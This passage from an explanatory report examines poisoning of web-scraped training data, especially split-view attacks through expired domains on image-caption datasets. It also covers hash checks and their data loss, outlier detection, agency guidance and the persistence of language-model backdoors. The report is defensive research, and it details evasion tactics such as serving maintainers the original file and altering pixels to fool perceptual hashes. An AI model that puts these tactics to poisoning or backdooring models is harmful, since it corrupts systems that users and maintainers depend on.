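General damage to a model depends instead on the poisoned share of its training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured language models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on clean text when a share ε of the training data was poisoned. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. If a dataset grows tenfold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, ε falls to a tenth and this damage shrinks by a factor of 10^a. Someone who controls 0.05% of a dataset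 can therefore plant a specific error more easily than they can degrade the whole model.

### Whether poison survives filtering

Carlini and colleagues put their false images directly into the training set, but material that an attacker posts on the open web may never reach one. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much would be lost along the way if an attacker posted comments on other people's web pages. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments the researchers planted in stored copies. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents.

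The buyer of an expired domain avoids most of these losses. The index already directs users to the buyer's page, and the replacement never goes through the maintainer's filters. Only checks that users run on their own downloads can remove it. The 0.13% is therefore a poor estimate for URL-list datasets, and probably much too low.

DFRLab got a similar result for another Russian operation. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the operation's pages, but the researchers could not get Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, to reproduce any of them. The model did complete a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The test detects only text that a model has memorised, so the operation's pages may still have been in the training data.

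Later training can also weaken poison that does get through. Graf and colleagues planted claims favouring one company over a competitor, which made up 0.1% of the training text. This raised their largest model's preference for that company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. Souly and colleagues likewise found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Carlini and colleagues did not test whether their attacks would survive more training. However, many people use CLIP models without further training, and the Stable Diffusion filter works directly with CLIP's vectors.

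## Countermeasures and what they cost

Split-view poisoning works because the user cannot tell whether a downloaded picture is the one the maintainer saw. A maintainer can fix this by publishing a fingerprint of every picture, but discarding pictures that don't match their fingerprints also removes many harmless ones.

### Checking a file against its hash

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from all the bytes of a file. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size and a very different hash if a single byte changes. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

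When the maintainer collects the lighthouse photograph x, they compute h = H(x) and publish (url, c, h) instead of (url, c). The student later downloads x′ from the same address and computes H(x′). If the result equals h, the two files are identical and the student keeps the picture. Otherwise the download tool discards it. An attacker who owns the guesthouse's domain can still send the student a picture of an oil rig, but the tool will keep it out of the training set.

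Hashes need little storage. At 32 bytes each, hashes for all the pictures in LAION-5B would take up about 187 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the size of the existing index.

Checking downloads against hashes in the index works only if the maintainer is honest, everybody receives the same index and the download tool makes the comparison. The hash must also date from before any attack, because a hash of a replaced file would match the replacement instead of the original. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of published indexes, so that a compromised maintainer could not secretly give different indexes to different users. Hashes cannot recover lost content, but they can confirm that a copy found elsewhere matches the original.

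### How much data the check discards

Carlini and colleagues compared the files from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M with what the same addresses returned in 2023.

| Result in 2023 | Images | Share of the 2018 files |
|---|---|---|
| No longer online | 0.4 million | 12% |
| Online, but the hash differs | 1.8 million | 55% |
| Online, and the hash matches | 1.1 million | 33% |

The check rejects 62% of the files that still download, which would leave a user with 1.1 million images instead of 2.9 million. It removes four and a half times as many images as link rot did.

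Most of the rejected images are probably harmless, since a website changes every hash when it recompresses its pictures. The 2022 survey found about 34,000 of this dataset's images on expired domains, so the check discards more than 50 changed images for each image exposed in that way. The comparison covers one dataset over five years, and a newer dataset would probably lose less.

A perceptual hash summarises an image's broad features, such as the pattern of light and dark areas, rather than its exact bytes, so it is meant to stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses the image. Checking perceptual hashes would probably keep many of the 1.8 million changed images. But an attacker can alter the pixels of the oil rig photograph slightly until its perceptual hash matches the lighthouse's. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their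 attack. They are still useful for catching accidental replacements, such as an "image unavailable" box, which are not designed to pass the check.

A narrower rule would discard a changed file only if its domain had also changed hands since the dataset's release. Carlini and colleagues looked for this combination when they searched for past attacks. They flagged only three of the Conceptual Captions 3M domains with more than ten images, so the rule would have discarded far fewer than 1.8 million pictures. However, it would miss an attacker who broke into a website, and it requires registration records for every domain.

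### Which datasets have hashes

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets in their study. They report that six then added SHA-256 hashes: the two Conceptual Captions collections, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The table also includes later releases.

| Dataset | Hash of the content |
|---|---|
| FaceScrub and PubFig | Cryptographic, already present before the study |
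| Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M | SHA-256, added after the study |
| LAION-400M | SHA-256, added after the study as an option |
| LAION-5B and Re-LAION-5B | Cryptographic, computed in early 2023 |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual only |
| MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELICS (2023) | None when Carlini and colleagues checked |
| CommonPool (2023) | SHA-256, in the index |
| RefinedGAW (2026) | Shortened SHA-256 of the extracted text |

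Published hashes protect only the users who check them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of the two older face datasets and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. They also added a check to *img2dataset*, but it is off by default. According to its documentation, the tool computes a SHA-256 hash of every file it downloads but compares it with the published hash only if the user names the column that holds the published hashes. Some of the images that the check rejects are still good, according to the same documentation.

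Gadre and colleagues included SHA-256 hashes in CommonPool's index and describe them as a safeguard against data poisoning. LAION computed its hashes only in early 2023, in response to the poisoning study, although LAION-5B draws on crawls up to September 2022. The announcement of Re-LAION-5B does not state when LAION downloaded the files it hashed. If it downloaded them again in 2023, any picture replaced by then would have a hash that matches the replacement.

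The announcement also describes these hashes as MD5 and SHA-1, not SHA-256. Researchers can construct two different files with the same hash under either of these older functions. This weakness matters less here because the buyer of an expired domain would have to match the hash of a picture that somebody else made, which is much harder.

Idahl and colleagues' download tool for RefinedGAW, the index of German academic texts, hashes the extracted text instead of the file, so it fails to recognise most of the PDFs that are still intact. Maintainers should therefore hash the raw file.

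### Whether the attack reveals anything new

The programme committee of the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper by Carlini and colleagues but published a reservation with it. The attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so the reviewers thought it revealed no fundamental flaw in established security mechanisms and no overlooked vulnerability.

Carlini and colleagues replied that such checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade, and from three more released after their paper first appeared. They compared the attack with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Programmers have a complete defence against that too, but do not always use it. Carlini and colleagues also explained that some datasets leave hashes out because enforcing them would discard too much data. Conceptual Captions 3M, for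 example, would shrink to a third of its size. LAION made its hashes optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

The reviewers are right that the attack breaks no cryptography, but they overlook how much data a maintainer must give up to enforce the missing hash check. The Conceptual Captions test shows that the loss is large. CommonPool shows that publishing hashes is practical even for 12.8 billion pairs, but doing so leaves each user to decide whether to accept that loss.

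### Keeping a copy

Hosting the files themselves avoids the choice between safety and size. The maintainer stores the pictures, everyone downloads the same ones, and a hash check rejects only damaged or altered copies. Carlini and colleagues cite YFCC100M, a collection of photographs and videos from Flickr, as an example. They consider the approach unrealistic for most web-scale datasets because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

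Open licences solve the copyright problem but change what the dataset contains. German Commons, a text collection, draws on 41 sources, all openly licensed, and includes many books and legal texts. Idahl and colleagues searched it for near-copies of the German texts in RefinedGAW and found possible matches for 0.05% of the HTML pages and 0.10% of the PDFs, so a researcher who needs web pages cannot simply switch to such a collection.

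Private copies, such as the 2021 downloads of Conceptual Captions that some researchers still use, preserve the original selection for those who have them. Other researchers cannot check the results unless the holder can lawfully share the files. Controlled access is a compromise. For example, Idahl and colleagues may give named researchers temporary access to the full RefinedGAW texts for non-commercial replication, on condition that the researchers do not share the texts further. This works only as long as the holder is willing to store the texts and handle requests. Idahl and colleagues also cite a proposal for a legal right to share research datasets for verification.

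Public web archives can supply some of the missing pages. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked 5.4 million addresses from a Pew Research Center study against the Wayback Machine, the archive's collection of old web pages.

| Status of the address | Share of all addresses |
|---|---|
| Online and archived | 56% |
| Online but not archived | 18% |
| Dead but archived | 16% |
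| Dead and not archived | about 10% |

The archive therefore has a copy of about three fifths of the dead pages. The proportion is lower for older pages. Of the general web pages from 2013, 38% were dead, and the archive had fewer than two fifths of those. It had almost all the dead pages from the last three years of the sample, but mainly because it had imported recent data from Common Crawl, the source of much of Pew's sample.

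These figures don't reliably indicate how many dataset images the archive could restore. They mostly cover web pages, and Common Crawl collects few image files. The researchers also checked status codes but not content, so an archived error page could count as a successful recovery. Login walls, blocked crawlers and limited resources prevent the archive from saving everything. A user who finds an old copy still needs a hash to confirm that it is the image the maintainer saw and not a later replacement.

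### Removing images from a dataset

Every stored copy weakens people's control over their pictures, because it still contains photographs they have since deleted from the web. The URL-list format also has a drawback, since it places a legal burden on users. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that each user who downloads the images is responsible for following the terms of the websites that host them.

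For Re-LAION-5B, LAION removed 2,236 links from the index itself after comparing its dataset with lists of known child sexual abuse material from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and a Stanford researcher. The first two organisations supplied over 16 million hashes. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. Stanford had found 1,008 live links in December 2023.

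The hashes that LAION had computed to prevent poisoning made this comparison possible without anyone opening the pictures. Of the 18 matches with the Internet Watch Foundation's list, 17 came from hashes of image files and one from the hash of an address. LAION also removed links from a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported for possibly revealing private information about children, although it could confirm the problem for only some of them.

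*Who's in and who's out?* warns that people with an old copy of an index could compare it with the cleaned version to find the illegal material. LAION removed many other links at the same time, so the comparison does not identify the illegal ones. The less strict of its two new versions omits about 65 million entries, or roughly 29,000 for every suspect link. Owners of old copies can use the same comparison to clean their data, but LAION cannot make them do so, and removing an entry does not change models that have already learned from it.

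Replacing the dataset makes experiments slightly harder to reproduce. On Hugging Face, a notice titled *Access to this dataset has been disabled* has replaced one copy of the original index and directs visitors to Re-LAION-5B. LAION requires them to accept conditions and share their contact details before they can download the new version. Repeating an experiment on the original LAION-5B exactly therefore requires an old copy, which its owner should have cleaned. This loss is reasonable given what the links led to. The difference between the versions is easier to handle if papers name the one they used.

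### Looking for poison after the download

A user can also inspect the images themselves, without the original hashes. Huang and colleagues train a CLIP model on the suspect data, compute a vector for every image, and compare each image with a random batch of about 1,000 others. For an image q, let d(q) be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. One of their scores is the average of d(q)/d(o) over the k nearest neighbours o. A score well above 1 means that q is more isolated than its neighbours.

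This works because poisoned images resemble one another but are rare. If one image in 10,000 is poisoned, a poisoned image has a 90% chance of sharing its batch of 1,024 with only clean images, in which case all its neighbours are distant.

In an attack on a single picture, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one 99.96% of the time with one type of CLIP model and 98.5% with another. These rates would still produce many false alarms in a dataset of 2.3 million images, where an average poisoned image would rank below about 900 clean ones with the first model and about 34,000 with the second.

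Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest scores from their poisoned datasets and trained new models. The success rate of most attacks fell below 1%, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, partly because the removed images included placeholders and other useless pictures. This method discards far fewer images than exact hashes, which would remove 62% of the same collection.

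The scan took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, but training the first model took about 100 processor-hours. For Conceptual Captions 12M, it took 400 hours. A team must then train the clean model, so it trains twice instead of once, although it can scan with a model that takes less compute to train. With one model, the method was weakest when the attacker added a trigger only to images whose captions already named the target. It then ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 71% of the time, though the attack succeeded in only 19% of cases.

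A simpler check would catch the crudest attacks. In the LAION-400M experiment, the attacker used the same picture for 1,000 different captions. Because *img2dataset* records a hash for every download, a user could list the files that occur hundreds of times and look at them. The attacker could evade this check by altering a few pixels in each copy, but it would still find many placeholder images.

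### What security agencies recommend

In May 2025, US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies issued joint guidance, the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). It names LAION-2B and COYO-700M as vulnerable to split-view poisoning, and advises maintainers to publish a hash of every raw file and users to discard any file that doesn't match its hash. It also advises maintainers to download the data again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. The guidance does not say how much harmless data would be lost by following this advice. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, but does not require them to follow it.

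Downloading a large dataset repeatedly is expensive for the maintainer, and an attacker can evade this check more easily than a hash check by the user. The attacker's server could recognise the maintainer's connection and return the original image of a lighthouse, while sending everyone else an image of an oil rig.

The agencies also want maintainers to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material at publication. For billions of image-caption pairs, maintainers would have little besides automatic filters to base this on. For less curated web crawls, the agencies suggest trusting a pair only if it appears on many websites. This would make poisoning more expensive, but it would also exclude most pictures that appear in only one place. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check such data properly not to use it for now.

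### What to record and ask for

A maintainer should record each file's download time and publish a SHA-256 hash of the raw bytes from that download. Each edition of the index needs a version number and a note of how many entries the maintainer removed and why. Any official download script should compare the hashes by default and save the result, even if it lets the user decide whether to discard a file.

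A user should record the index version, the download dates, and the download tool's name, version and settings, including time limits and the treatment of robots.txt. The most useful record is a list of the entries used in training, with the hash of each file. The user can usually publish this list without the pictures, which lets another team measure how much its own copy differs. The user should also report how many files failed the hash check and whether the model trained on them.

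A reviewer can ask for these figures and for the number of pairs used in training. If the paper compares a new method with an older result, the reviewer should ask whether both models trained on the same files. If the model is meant for security-sensitive use, the reviewer should also ask what the team did about changed files on domains with new owners.
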